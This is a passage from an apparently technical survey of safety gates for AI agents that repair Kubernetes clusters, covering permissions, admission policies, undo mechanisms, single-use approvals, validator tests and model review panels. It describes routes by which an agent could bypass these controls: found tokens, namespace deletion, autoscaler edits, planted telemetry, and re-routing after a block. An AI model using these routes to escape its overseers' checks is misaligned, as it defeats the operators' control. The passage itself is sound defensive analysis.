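A rollback can also stall when the quota has no room for its first new pod. Setting the Deployment's maxUnavailable to 1 would avoid this, because Kubernetes could then remove a faulty pod first and use the freed quota for the new one. A gate could check both the quota and this setting before a rollback.

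The quota check also does not test whether any node has room, so a pod can pass it and then wait indefinitely for a place to run.

### What a dry run can test

Kubernetes lets a program test a request with a server-side dry run. The API server runs the usual permission, format and admission checks and returns the object it would have stored, but stores nothing. This catches mistakes that a validator with its own copy of the rules might miss, such as a misspelt field or a breach of a company policy that the validator's developers didn't know about. It also lets the person who approves repairs see exactly what would be stored. Podala Narasimha recommends showing that person the difference between the current object and the dry-run result.

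A dry run stops before the object is stored, and most of what matters in a repair happens after that. In the quota example, a dry run of the change to three replicas succeeds because no control loop tries to create the third pod. A dry run also can't show whether a node has space, the new image starts or latency improves, so adding a replica of the slow image would pass every time. It tests the request against the cluster as it is at that moment, so the result may no longer hold if an administrator changes a policy before the real request.

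The API server requires the same permissions for a dry run as for the real change, so a planner that did dry runs of its own proposals would need credentials that could also carry them out. Systems that keep credentials away from the planner should therefore do the dry run on the executor's side of the gate and can return the result to the planner as text.

### Permissions

Kubernetes uses role-based access control (RBAC) to decide who may do what. A role lists operations, such as reading, updating or deleting, and the types of object they apply to. An administrator grants the role to a person or to a service account, which is an identity for a program. Roles only add permissions, so anything that no role grants is forbidden. A role can apply to one namespace or to the whole cluster.

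Podala Narasimha would give agents roles limited to single namespaces, read-only by default, and never a cluster-wide role that can write. Even in those namespaces, the paper excludes several permissions that lead directly to greater privileges, including running commands inside pods, reading secrets, issuing tokens for service accounts and editing the access rules.

These permissions can be fairly fine-grained. Kubernetes controls access to a Deployment's replica count separately, so an executor that only scales services needs no right to edit their pod templates. ARBITER's executor needs that right for CPU changes and image rollbacks. RBAC cannot narrow it further, so an identity that may update a template may write any image into it. RBAC also cannot permit scaling while forbidding scaling to zero, because it checks the type of operation, not the values in the request.

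### A rule about what agents may write

An admission policy can consider those values. Administrators write it as a set of short expressions that the API server evaluates for each matching request, with access to the object both before and after the change. Podala Narasimha gives an example for agents that covers requests to create, update or delete two kinds of workload, Deployments and StatefulSets (the equivalent for programs that keep data). It applies when the sender's service account is in a namespace called "agents" and refuses three things:

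- any change to these workloads in the agents' own namespace or in namespaces whose names begin with "kube-", where Kubernetes keeps its own components
- any deletion of such a workload
- any change that sets its number of replicas to zero

The API server also rejects the request if it cannot evaluate the policy. Operators could add some of ARBITER's limits in the same form. For example, a rule could reproduce ARBITER's cap on added replicas by allowing the new replica count to exceed the old one by at most one. But the expressions cannot take past requests into account, so they could not stop a planner from adding ten replicas one at a time.

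The example policy leaves an agent several ways to reach the forbidden result. An agent with the right permissions could delete pods directly, which the policy does not cover. It could also delete the whole namespace, and Kubernetes would then remove the Deployments under its own identity, which the policy does not match. *Kubernetes v1.37: Garhwal* (2026) announces that the Horizontal Pod Autoscaler can now scale some services to zero by default, if they use metrics other than CPU and memory. An agent that could edit such an autoscaler could set its minimum to zero and wait for a quiet period. Narrow RBAC permissions would prevent all of these actions, so the policy depends on them.

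A policy that checks the sender's identity can also miss changes that agents initiate. In Podala Narasimha's full design, agents do not contact the API server. Separate tool servers in another namespace hold the credentials and make the changes, so the printed policy would not match their requests, though the design does call for policies that cover the tools' identities. The paper also suggests that an agent working for a person could send requests in that person's name, so that RBAC applies the person's permissions. The API server would then evaluate the policy with the person's name, and a rule written for agents would not apply.

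The rule about zero replicas may also have a gap. It allows any object that has no replica field, which is sensible for a Deployment because a missing number means one. But a request that changes only the replica count uses a different object. In that object a missing number means zero, and Kubernetes normally omits a zero when it converts the object, so the rule might allow a plain request to scale to zero. An operator could check this with one dry run.

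Podala Narasimha reports no measurements and leaves experiments to future work. The paper argues that the log-line attack would have to defeat three layers: the separation between the agent that reads logs and the one that plans, the tool gateway, and the API server's policy. This plausibly explains why layers help, but nobody has yet tested it on this design.

### Why the rule belongs at the API server

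Complete mediation is the computer security principle that every request must pass a check. A validator provides this only if the agent has no other route to the cluster. An agent that finds a working token for its own service account can call the API server directly, bypassing the typed form, the list of permitted actions and the safety budget. RBAC and the admission policy still apply, because the API server applies them to the identity in the token, whichever program sent the request.

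Podala Narasimha therefore repeats some rules in both places. The gateway in front of the tools has more information about the task and can reject a bad request earlier, while the API server covers requests that bypass the gateway. Operators have to keep the two versions of each rule consistent. The rules also fail if the agent finds and uses someone else's token, such as an administrator's, because the policy can no longer identify the request as coming from an agent.

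Someone with enough permissions could also remove the policy. Kubernetes' *Admission Policies That Can't Be Deleted* (2026) explains that these policies are normally objects in the cluster, and that the API server does not apply them to requests that change the policies themselves. This prevents a faulty policy from locking everyone out, but it also means no policy of this kind can stop its own deletion. A new cluster also lacks this protection from the time its API server starts until someone creates the policy.

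Version 1.36 introduced a remedy, which moved from alpha to beta in version 1.37. The API server can load policies from files on its own disk before it accepts any requests, and nobody can remove those policies through the API. These policies can also protect ordinary policies from being changed or deleted. If a file is invalid at startup, the server refuses to start. If someone later replaces a valid file with an invalid one, the server keeps using the previous version. In a cluster with several API servers, each server reads its own files and Kubernetes does not synchronise them, so an agent might get a different answer depending on which server handles its request.

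These controls cover only changes made through the Kubernetes API. An agent that also holds cloud provider credentials could delete the virtual machine under a node. Kubernetes would detect a node failure, but no role, quota, admission policy or disruption budget in the cluster could have blocked the deletion.

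## What can be proved about a gate

ARBITER's checks and Kubernetes' own rules both work by refusing requests. Tests of such checks cover only the requests someone thought to try, but a proof can cover every request an agent might make. Several proofs apply to repair gates, but each depends on assumptions a live cluster may not meet.

### Rules that a gate can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, analysed monitors that watch a program's steps and stop the program when its next step would break a rule. Firewalls and many operating-system checks work this way, as does a repair gate, although the gate refuses a single action and lets the agent continue. Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties, rules that some bad thing never happens. A program breaks such a rule at a definite step, and nothing it does later can undo the violation. "Never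 scale the checkout service to zero" is a safety property, and a gate can enforce it by refusing any request to do so.

"The service eventually recovers" is not a safety property, because no single step permanently breaks it. However long the service has been slow, it may still recover in the next minute. The monitor also has no information about future steps, so it can't refuse a repair on the grounds that the repair will later turn out badly.

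A deadline turns some of these rules into safety properties. In Schneider's example, the rule that nobody waits forever for a shared resource becomes a safety property once it sets a maximum wait. By the same reasoning, "latency is back under 300 milliseconds within ten minutes of a repair" is a safety property. A gate still cannot enforce it, because refusing the agent's requests does not stop the clock or speed up the service. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, extended the theory to cover this by separating the actions a monitor can block from those it can only observe. In a cluster, a gate can block the agent's proposals but can only observe node failures, traffic surges and changes made by other programs.

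A gate can therefore guarantee that an agent never takes certain actions, but not that a permitted repair will work. It can still enforce more than ARBITER does. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, considers a cap on the total money an agent may send to each recipient in a day. A gate can enforce this with one counter per recipient per day. A cap on the replicas added to each service per hour has the same form, so ARBITER could in theory stop a planner that adds ten replicas one at a time.

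Ray also gives the rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. No gate can enforce this rule without blocking legitimate actions. If the gate allows a payment, the confirmation may never come, but if it blocks the payment, it may stop one that the agent would have confirmed. Some repairs pose the same problem. For example, an agent that suspends nightly backups to free up a node should resume them later, but a check at the moment of suspension cannot ensure that it does.

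These results assume that the gate can determine with certainty whether an action fits the rule. It can do this when the rule depends on the number of replicas, but not when it depends on whether another replica will help. For uncertain judgements, Ray shows that any given rate of missed violations has a lowest achievable rate of false blocks, which no other rule or combination of judges can beat using the same information. In the slow web server incident, a stricter confidence threshold would only have exchanged one kind of error for the other, while a record of the recent image change could have reduced both.

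That calculation also assumes that a refusal does not affect what the agent proposes next. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that models sometimes find another unsafe route after a gate blocks the direct one. A gate's error rates in use may therefore differ from those measured on recordings of agents that ran without a gate.

Operators can combine gates without losing any guarantees. Schneider shows that monitors used together enforce all of their separate rules, so an admission policy in the API server does not weaken ARBITER's validator. Operators can also replace a rule with a stricter one and the original will still hold, but the gate will wrongly block more actions. A gate that blocks every action satisfies every safety property, but it also prevents the agent from repairing anything.

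### Judging a repair after it has run

A gate that decides beforehand has to predict what a repair will do. The alternative is to run the repair, measure the result and undo it if things got worse. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent system that does this, and a later version of the system achieved the best repair rate in SREGym. The system groups changes into transactions, each of which it either keeps or reverses as a whole. Its safety property, Transactional No-Regression, is that no completed transaction leaves the cluster worse than the agent found it.

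"Worse" needs a number. Chen and colleagues define the severity of a state s as

μ(s) = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L

where A is the number of active alerts, V the number of violated service agreements and L the number of unhealthy nodes. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive numbers that express how much each kind of problem matters. If the whole system is down, the severity is infinite.

Each attempted repair then has three steps:

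1. The system records the current state and its severity.
2. The agent runs its commands, up to a fixed maximum (20 by default).
3. The system measures severity again. It keeps the changes if severity is the same or lower, and otherwise restores the recorded state.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two examples. In both, severity starts at 15, and the agent scales a service to zero, installs an image and scales back to three replicas. In the first example the image is faulty, and severity rises to 24 and then 30. Because severity ends higher than it started, the system undoes all three changes and severity returns to 15. In the second example the image is good. Severity rises to 22 while the service is down and then falls to 11, so the system keeps the changes. Podala Narasimha's admission policy would have blocked both repairs at the first step, because it forbids scaling to zero.

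The guarantee depends on two main assumptions. The first is exclusive writing, meaning that only one agent at a time can change the cluster. The second is faithful undo, meaning that undoing a transaction restores the recorded state exactly.

For the proof, let b be the severity when the system first detects the fault. Reading data does not change the cluster, so severity stays at b while the agent investigates. If the system keeps a transaction, severity is no higher than it was before, and if the system undoes the transaction, severity returns to exactly what it was. Neither outcome can raise severity, so it is at most b after any number of transactions.

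The proof covers only the states between transactions. Users also experience the states during a transaction, which in the first example include a period at severity 30, twice the starting value. The 20-command limit is meant to keep such periods short, but a single rollout can take a long time. The proof also doesn't show that any repair works, since an agent that never acts would keep severity at or below b too.

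### Where the assumptions fail

STRATUS keeps a list of the agent's changes and undoes them from last to first. This suits Kubernetes, because writing back an old description usually returns the cluster to the state it describes. STRATUS is supposed to reject any action it cannot undo, and it makes some destructive actions reversible, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may miss some destructive actions, and that undo is hard for data inside applications and for effects outside the cluster.

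Suppose an agent deletes and recreates a database's storage claim, the object that requests a disk, to fix a pod that will not start. If the cluster deletes disks along with their claims, the data is gone. Undo is not faithful in this case, because it restores only the text of the old claim, and Kubernetes supplies a new, empty disk. The database may then start normally, every alert may clear, and the severity formula may give zero even though the customers' records are missing.

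Sent messages can't be undone either. If an agent restarts a program that emails order confirmations, and the program resends the last thousand, restoring the old settings does not recall the emails. Only a check beforehand can protect against actions like these.

Exclusive writing fails more often, because STRATUS's lock covers only its own agents. The horizontal pod autoscaler, other tools and human engineers can all change the cluster while a transaction is open. An engineer might install an urgent security fix during a repair. If the repair fails, restoring the recorded description could remove the fix.

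The cluster's condition changes even if nobody else writes to it. A node that fails between two transactions can push severity above b, even though the agent did nothing wrong. Outside events can also distort the comparison. If traffic happens to fall during a useless repair, the repair appears to have worked and the system keeps it. The system may also undo a good repair because a node failed while it was under way.

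The severity formula can score a harmful change as an improvement. With all weights set to 1, a change that clears five alerts but takes three nodes out of service lowers severity by two. Severity is still a broader measure than pod readiness, which ARBITER's rollback monitor checks.

### What undo added in tests

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on two sets of faults in live test clusters, 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab and 18 from ITBench. They also tested two reduced versions of STRATUS, one that made a single attempt per problem and one that could retry but started each new attempt from whatever state the last one had left. The table shows the share of problems solved with GPT-4o.

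| Agent | AIOpsLab | ITBench |
|---|---|---|
| STRATUS | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| STRATUS, retries without undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
| STRATUS, one attempt | 15.4% | 11.1% |
| Best earlier agent | 46.2% | 9.2% |

With each of three models, STRATUS solved at least 1.5 times as many problems as the best earlier agent. It was also slower and more expensive, taking about 14 minutes and 88 cents per problem on AIOpsLab, compared with under four minutes and 21 cents for the best earlier agent.

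On AIOpsLab, STRATUS's advantage came from undoing and retrying. With one attempt, it solved two of the 13 problems, while the earlier agent solved six. With retries alone it solved three, and with both retries and undo it solved nine.

One of the nine shows why leftovers matter. Several databases could not start because the cluster had lost its storage classes, the objects that describe how to create disks. On its first attempt, the agent created one of the missing classes but specified Amazon's disk service, which the test cluster did not have. Kubernetes does not allow a class's disk service to be changed after creation, so correcting the class in place would have failed. STRATUS deleted it, and on the second attempt the agent created all six classes correctly and the service recovered. The formal rule would probably have kept the faulty class, because the class made nothing measurably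 worse. In practice, STRATUS is stricter and undoes any attempt that fails to clear the fault.

On ITBench, undo made no difference to the success rate. In eight of the 18 problems, restarting the affected pods was enough to clear the fault, so failed attempts left little that could obstruct the next one. The agent also noticed and corrected many of its own mistakes, such as invented image names.

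Later results suggest that undo matters less with a stronger model. STRATUS scored 78.5% on SREGym with Claude Sonnet 4.6, only slightly above the 75.6% that Clark and colleagues measured for Claude Code, a general coding agent using the same model without STRATUS's undo mechanism. When they added brief, unrelated disturbances, such as pods that crashed and recovered, STRATUS's score fell to 61.1%, while Claude Code's was nearly unchanged at 76.3%. The disturbances may have made good repairs look like failures, leading STRATUS to undo them, but Clark and colleagues did not test this.

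All these figures measure how often agents fixed the fault. Chen and colleagues did not report how often a cluster ended up worse than it began, which is what the proof is about.

### One permission for one action

A gate can also fail between approval and execution. An agent might get approval to drain a test node (move its pods elsewhere and take it out of service), then try to use that approval to drain a production node. Two tasks might use the same approval at the same time. If the cluster's reply gets lost, the agent might repeat a change that has already taken effect.

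*KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a design that prevents these three failures. A trusted controller checks each proposal against policy. If it approves, it signs a permission that names the exact action, target and parameters, the agent that may use it and an expiry time. Changing any of these invalidates the permission. Each permission also refers to a single-use allowance, stored in a record that all the gateways share.

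The agent presents the permission to a gateway, which holds the cluster's credentials. The gateway checks the signature and compares the request with the permission. It then marks the allowance as used, obtains a credential for the target, checks that the policy has not changed, and sends the request. The allowance stays marked as used even if a later step fails.

He and Yu prove two properties of this design. The first is that at most one attempt can spend each allowance. To spend it, a gateway must find it marked "unspent" and change the mark to "spent" in one indivisible step, so a second attempt always finds it spent. This assumes that all the gateways use the same record and that nobody restores an old copy of it. Restoring last night's backup, for example, could make spent allowances usable again.

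The second property is that a gateway sends a request only after the controller has signed a permission for that exact request, an allowance has then been spent, and the request has passed a final check against current policy. This holds even if an attacker controls everything the agent writes. It assumes that the controller is trustworthy, that nobody can forge its signature, and that the gateway is the only route to the cluster. Such a signature would also protect ARBITER against a planner that could edit stored plans and approve its own.

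Both properties concern only what the gateway sends, not its effect on the cluster. If no reply arrives, the gateway records the outcome as unknown and does not retry. This prevents a duplicate change, but if the request never reached the cluster, the repair must wait until someone confirms this and issues a new permission. That delay could prolong an outage.

Whether the action is still safe when it takes effect depends on the target. He and Yu distinguish three levels of protection. At the strongest level, the target checks the condition and makes the change in one indivisible step. At the middle level, the gateway checks just before sending, leaving a short gap when conditions can change. At the weakest level, the gateway only observes the result. Kubernetes' Eviction API comes close to the strongest level for disruption budgets, while ARBITER's own quota check is at the middle level.

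In tests by He and Yu, 32 or 128 clients tried to use the same single-use allowance at once. Across 82 allowances and 6,560 attempts, exactly one attempt succeeded for each allowance. In other tests, the gateway refused requests with a changed target, changed parameters or a forged approval before using up the allowance. When 32 identical calls arrived together, one change took effect. When the target made a change but its reply reported an error, the gateway refused a second call.

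In these tests, the code did what the proofs require, but the conditions were mild. Everything ran on one workstation, the target was a simple stand-in for a real cluster, and a script played the compromised agent. The tests did not cover crashes of the shared record or its recovery from a backup.

In one test, a deliberately permissive policy allowed an undesirable request to drain a node. The controller signed the permission, the gateway's checks passed, and the drain went ahead. Both proved properties held, because they guarantee only that the cluster receives what the controller approved. They don't stop an undesirable request that the policy allows.

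### Two safe drains that are unsafe together

He and Yu describe a service that runs on three nodes and needs two of them. One agent asks to drain the first node, and the controller approves because two healthy nodes would remain. Before that drain begins, a second agent asks to drain the second node. All three nodes are still healthy, so the controller approves this too. If both drains go ahead, only one node is left and the service fails.

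Each agent drained only the node it had named, once, using its own permission, so the single-use rule had nothing to prevent. KedgeFlow as built does not solve this problem, and He and Yu use the case to show what a later version would need. One remedy is a shared reservation, in which the first approval reserves the one node the service can spare, leaving none for the second. Alternatively, the target could check the number of healthy nodes in the same step as each drain.

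With respect to drains, "at least two nodes stay available" is a safety property, so Schneider's limit does not rule out enforcing it. But the monitor has to observe both drains, because two gates that each monitor one agent can both work correctly and still allow the drains to leave fewer than two nodes available.

The disruption budget is already a shared check of this kind for pods. Kubernetes' *Safely Drain a Node* explains that simultaneous drains still respect the budget, so if three pods run on separate nodes and the budget requires two, the second drain must wait. The budget would not help if two agents each raised the CPU of a different Deployment behind the same service, because those changes are rollouts, which disruption budgets don't limit.

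A more general remedy, proposed in *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026), is to let a change take effect only if every value the agent relied on is still the same at that moment. Both drain requests relied on there being three healthy nodes. The first drain leaves two, so the system would refuse the second request. The paper's prototype prevented all the injected conflicts and added an average of 3.22 milliseconds per change.

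In a busy cluster, though, a repair agent may read hundreds of metrics that change every few seconds, so a strict rule would block almost every change it proposed. He and Yu therefore also define a weaker version that checks the proposed change against current values and policy, even if the agent's original inputs have changed. Someone then has to specify which values matter for each action. If the list for a drain omits the number of healthy nodes, both drains pass again.

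## Replayed proposals and hostile inputs

Proofs don't show what models propose or whether a validator's code applies its own rules. Researchers can check both without using a cluster. They can give a model the evidence from a past incident and pass its answer to the validator, or write bad proposals by hand and submit those directly. Habibi and Leon-Garcia did both with ARBITER.

### Ten old incidents and a new one

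ARBITER saves the evidence document with every plan, so Habibi and Leon-Garcia could replay ten incidents that the rule-based planner had already handled. They gave each one to three Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7). All 30 answers matched the planner's, proposing a rollback to the same earlier image. An average call took two to four seconds and cost 0.2 to 4.1 cents, depending on the model.

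A model can therefore replace the rules here without changing the rest of the system. But the ten incidents were closer to one easy case than to ten separate ones. They all repeated one fault, the bad web server image in its two versions. The evidence included the image change, and rollback was one of only four permitted actions.

In the eleventh incident, which was harder, a "noisy neighbour" program was using up the CPU of the node that the web server ran on. No image had changed, so the rule-based planner fell back on its scoring formula, which scored raising the CPU limit at 0.83 and evicting the pod at 0.52. A higher limit would not have helped much while the pod shared a node with that neighbour. All three models chose eviction and cited a field in the evidence that listed the other programs on the node.

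The penalty on evictions caused most of the gap between the scores. But the formula implies that the planner's confidence was 0.85 for more CPU and 0.72 for eviction, so more CPU would have won even without the penalty. The rules did not use the decisive field. A developer could add a rule that does, and the models' advantage is that they did not need one. The evidence for that advantage comes from one incident, though, and Habibi and Leon-Garcia wrote the decisive field by hand because ARBITER did not yet record it.

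The models' choice also depended on the wording of the prompt. An earlier version listed eviction as a permitted action but explained only the other actions. Adding the missing explanation made all three models switch to eviction and did not change their answers to the other ten incidents. The validator could not have caught this mistake, because its limits allow both one eviction and an extra 0.1 CPU.

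### What 77 passes out of 78 mean

Habibi and Leon-Garcia recorded 78 model answers in all. The validator allowed 77 and refused the one that asked for three replicas. Thirty-three of the 78 came from the replays above, and another nine came from three incidents in Online Boutique, a demonstration web shop. The remaining 36 presumably came from earlier versions of the prompt.

In 77 of 78 proposals, the models used the required format and stayed within the limits. That matters to an operator because a planner whose proposals were repeatedly rejected would be useless. However, passing validation does not show that those 77 proposals were safe. A validator that allowed everything would have passed all 78, and models that responded to every incident by adding one more replica of the faulty image would have had a perfect pass rate.

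Some of the 77 were probably poor repairs. The 78 may include the models' three first answers to the noisy-neighbour incident, given before the prompt was corrected. If so, the validator refused at most one of them.

Measuring safety would require labeling each proposal by what it would have done to the cluster, then calculating the share of harmful proposals the validator allowed and the share of good ones it refused. The 78 answers provide neither rate, and even the single refusal is hard to classify because Habibi and Leon-Garcia do not report whether three replicas would have helped.

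### Eleven hostile inputs

For the second test, Habibi and Leon-Garcia gave the validator 11 bad proposals, and it rejected all of them. They were of four kinds:

| Kind of input | Examples | Check that stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown action | "delete_namespace", "kubectl_exec" | List of permitted actions |
| Huge parameter | 99 replicas, 50 CPUs | Safety budget |
| Unreadable text | Broken formatting, empty input | Format check |
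| Incomplete form | A required field left out | Format check |

These are sensible software tests that confirm the code contains the intended checks, but they are easy to pass. If someone had mistakenly set the replica cap to 50, the validator would still have refused the request for 99 replicas, though a request for two would have exposed the error.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses numbers to show that the evidence from a passed test depends on how differently faulty and sound systems would do on it. Suppose a faulty system fails a test 90% of the time and a sound one fails it 10% of the time. A single pass then cuts the odds that the system is faulty by a factor of nine. If the faulty system still fails 90% of the time but the sound one fails 85%, even five passes in a row cut those odds by a factor of less than eight.

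The important case missing from the tests is a well-formed proposal, within budget, for the wrong service. In the slow-image incident, a planner could request one more replica of the service that stores users' photos and report a confidence of 0.99. Under its rules, the validator would allow the proposal unless an operator had put that service on the deny-list.

The 11 inputs also went straight to the validator, so they did not test whether hostile text in the evidence would change what a model proposes. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, shows that planted telemetry can steer operations agents into harmful repairs, and proposes a defence called AIOpsShield that sanitises the telemetry.

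### How little zero failures can show

Suppose the validator wrongly accepts a share p of all hostile inputs, and the 11 tests were independent random draws from them. The chance of no failures is then (1 − p)¹¹. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/11) ≈ 0.24

A validator that let through nearly a quarter of hostile inputs would still pass all 11 tests about one time in twenty. Kaur calculates that it would take 299 tests without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that a validator lets through less than 1% of them.

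Even the 24% bound is too favorable to ARBITER. Kaur requires tests that are roughly independent and represent what the system will meet in use. Habibi and Leon-Garcia chose their inputs to exercise known rules, and several exercise the same one. Attackers also don't choose inputs at random. An attacker who finds a kind of harmful proposal that passes can send only that kind, which makes the failure rate 100%.

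Testing more inputs of the same four kinds would not help much. The validator is fixed code, so an engineer would learn little more from a thousand invented action names than from "delete_namespace". It would be better to test values just inside and just outside each limit, and to save large samples for the planner, whose output varies.

### Permitted repairs that do harm

*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much harm remains when a model is limited to a list of permitted actions. The researchers injected five kinds of fault into the same model social network, 100 times each, and measured collateral damage, the share of previously healthy services that got worse after the repair. Collateral damage was 25.6% when a language model's repairs ran directly, and 14.2% when the model had to choose from five typed actions, such as restarting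 a service or limiting its traffic. With a fixed runbook, it was 19.8%.

The typed list thus removed a little under half of the damage. It had no further checks behind it, so a validator with caps and feasibility checks might have removed more. Their own system, GuardedAct, cut the figure to 5.2% by first trying each action in a simulation built from the last five minutes of telemetry. It then computes

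rollback confidence = 1 − (B ÷ Bmax) × (1 − r)

where B is the simulated damage to the target and the services connected to it, Bmax is the largest such damage among the actions under consideration, and r is a score from 0 to 1 for how easily that type of action can be undone. Actions that score at least 0.6 run automatically, and a person reviews the others. People had to review 35% of actions.

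Cai and colleagues set r at 0.90 for rolling back a configuration, so the formula's score for that action can never fall below 0.9. The rollback would run automatically even if the simulation showed it to be the most damaging option. A stricter threshold would prevent this only if it exceeded 0.9. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 reduced the rate of harm from 12% to under 2%, but it also reduced the share of faults repaired from 94% to 65% and increased the share of actions sent to people from 5% to 80%.

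The tests also assumed that the diagnosis identified the right service. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that an action can still run automatically if it looks safe in the simulation but targets the wrong service. ARBITER's hostile inputs did not include such an action.

### Wrong target, wrong action

Security teams face a similar problem, because their models read alerts that attackers have partly written. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the model can propose only six kinds of action, including blocking a network address, killing a process and disabling a user. Fixed code checks the format of each argument and inserts it into a prepared command, so the model never writes a command itself.

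A separate layer screens what the model reads by first having a model judge whether the text contains an attack. Koutidis and colleagues tested this with 200 hostile requests hidden in text that looked like log entries. Without the screen, the model recognised 50 of them (25.0%). With it, 189 (94.5%) were recognised, and one of 1,000 harmless log lines was wrongly blocked. The median time per call rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds.

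That is a large improvement, but an attacker can keep trying until something gets through. The hostile requests also came from public collections of requests that chatbots should refuse. A planted line that reads like ordinary operational advice, as in Podala Narasimha's checkout example, may be harder to recognise. A simpler, fixed-code filter caught all 50 inputs disguised with techniques such as look-alike letters or encoded text, but Koutidis and colleagues had written it to reverse exactly those disguises.

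In a later test, three staged attacks run through the system produced 54 alerts, and the model proposed 41 actions. Every action required a person's approval and the system carried out none, so the test covers only the model's proposals.

In the first attack, someone was guessing passwords, and the model correctly proposed 36 times to block the attacker's address. In the second, an attacker had started a program that gave remote control of the machine. The model was right to propose killing a process, but it took the target from the wrong field of the alert. The argument check would have refused this proposal because the value did not have the expected format.

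The third attack used a valid account. The appropriate response was to disable the user, but the model four times proposed blocking the address in the log instead. That action was on the list of six and the address was in the right format, so the proposals passed both checks. The closed vocabulary limited the model to those six actions but did not ensure that it chose the appropriate one.

Koutidis and colleagues count both errors as contained, which is fair for the wrong target but generous for the wrong action. The attacker could log in to the same account from another address, and blocking an address shared by an office would cut off everyone there. The six permitted actions also include deleting files, so a model that picks the wrong one could do real damage.

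The argument check is also narrow. If the wrong field had happened to contain a valid process number, the proposal would probably have passed. Similarly, in Kubernetes, a misspelt Deployment name causes an error, but the name of the wrong Deployment does not.

### Asking other models

Fixed code misses these cases because recognising them takes judgement. One response is to have other models supply that judgement. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to free disk space on a backup volume. The agent proposes emptying a folder called "active", taking the name to mean backups still in progress. The folder holds the database's only usable restore points. The command is well formed and the agent has permission to run it, but a reviewer who thought about recovery might object.

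Their system sends each proposal and its supporting evidence to a panel of two, four or seven models, depending on how serious the consequences could be. The reviewers come from different model families, have different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator, and cannot change anything. Trusted code adds up the approvals, giving more weight to reviewers with a better record, and certain roles can veto a change. The system adjusts each reviewer's stated confidence according to its past accuracy, whereas ARBITER takes a model's stated confidence at face value.

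He and Yu tested the panel on invented changes to Kubernetes, databases and access rules:

| Reviewer | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes refused |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| One model checking its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel using a single model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Mixed panel | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The mixed panel approved about two unsafe changes in 600 trials (120 changes, each tried five times). The median review took between 1.5 and 4.1 seconds. When He and Yu replaced the varied specialist roles with generic ones, the panel did much worse, approving 14.8% of unsafe changes and refusing 15.1% of safe ones.

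The comparison with fixed rules is limited because the rules received only the request and its labels, while the reviewers also had the evidence and a snapshot of the system. He and Yu decided which changes were unsafe by running fixed tests on that same information and then checking the labels by hand. Fixed code with the right data and rule could therefore have caught most of the unsafe changes in these scenarios. The models offered a way to catch them without anyone writing each rule in advance. Real changes may also be harder, because the scenarios came from templates and He and Yu tuned the panel on other examples from the same set.

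### When reviewers make the same mistake

A panel helps most if its members make different mistakes. Statisticians express the loss from shared errors as an effective number of independent reviewers:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of reviewers and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if all the reviewers are wrong on the same cases.

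Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten model judges that compared pairs of answers, so the ten provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Stronger models shared more of their errors. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their correlation was 0.56, so together they provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected by chance.

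*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found much the same for nine models from seven families. The best single model matched or beat the whole panel, and cleverer ways of counting the votes made little difference. On one set of questions, the panel's unanimous answers were right only 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

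A reviewer can also make the same mistake as the planner. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that model judges overrate weaker models because they accept wrong answers they would have given too. A reviewer that settles on the first plausible anomaly, as the agents in SREGym did, would find a planner's hasty diagnosis convincing.

None of these studies of judges used cluster repairs, and most counted simple majorities. He and Yu's panel has vetoes and a stricter threshold, so shared errors may hurt it less. They simulated reviewers whose errors were increasingly correlated. The panel approved 0.8% of unsafe changes at a correlation of 0.5, 2.6% at 0.75, and 8.4% at 1. If the correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured applied here, the panel would still do far better than a single model.

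The simulation began with mistakes the reviewers had made on ordinary proposals. An attacker could instead cause all the reviewers to err together, because the evidence they each read may contain the same planted text. He and Yu recognise this risk but do not report testing it. An accidental error in the shared material could have the same effect. In ARBITER's replay, one explanation missing from the prompt changed the choice of all three models.

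These risks are easier to accept if the panel comes after the validator and can only refuse a change or send it to a person. A misled panel then cannot approve anything the fixed rules forbid. It can still block good repairs, and refusing 3.1% of safe changes could be harmful during an outage. Operators could limit that harm by skipping the panel for actions with a well-tested rollback and using it for changes such as a new database format. Bilal and colleagues argue that each organisation should specify which changes the panel reviews in its policy, not leave this to the prompt.

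## Fault injection on live clusters

Researchers inject faults into live test clusters and let the repair system act to see what an accepted repair does to a running system. Replaying proposals shows only which ones a validator accepts.

### ARBITER's experiments

Habibi and Leon-Garcia tested ARBITER on a four-node cluster. Most experiments used the model social network, which has about 25 services, under a steady load of 400 requests per second. They ran each condition five times, except on a second application, the Online Boutique web shop, where they ran each three times.

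| Fault | Compared with | What counted as success | ARBITER's successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad image, in two versions | No controller; HPA | Rolling back the image | 10 of 10 |
| CPU pressure behind the web server | HPA | Acting on the right service | 5 of 5 with rules, 5 of 5 with Sonnet 4.6 |
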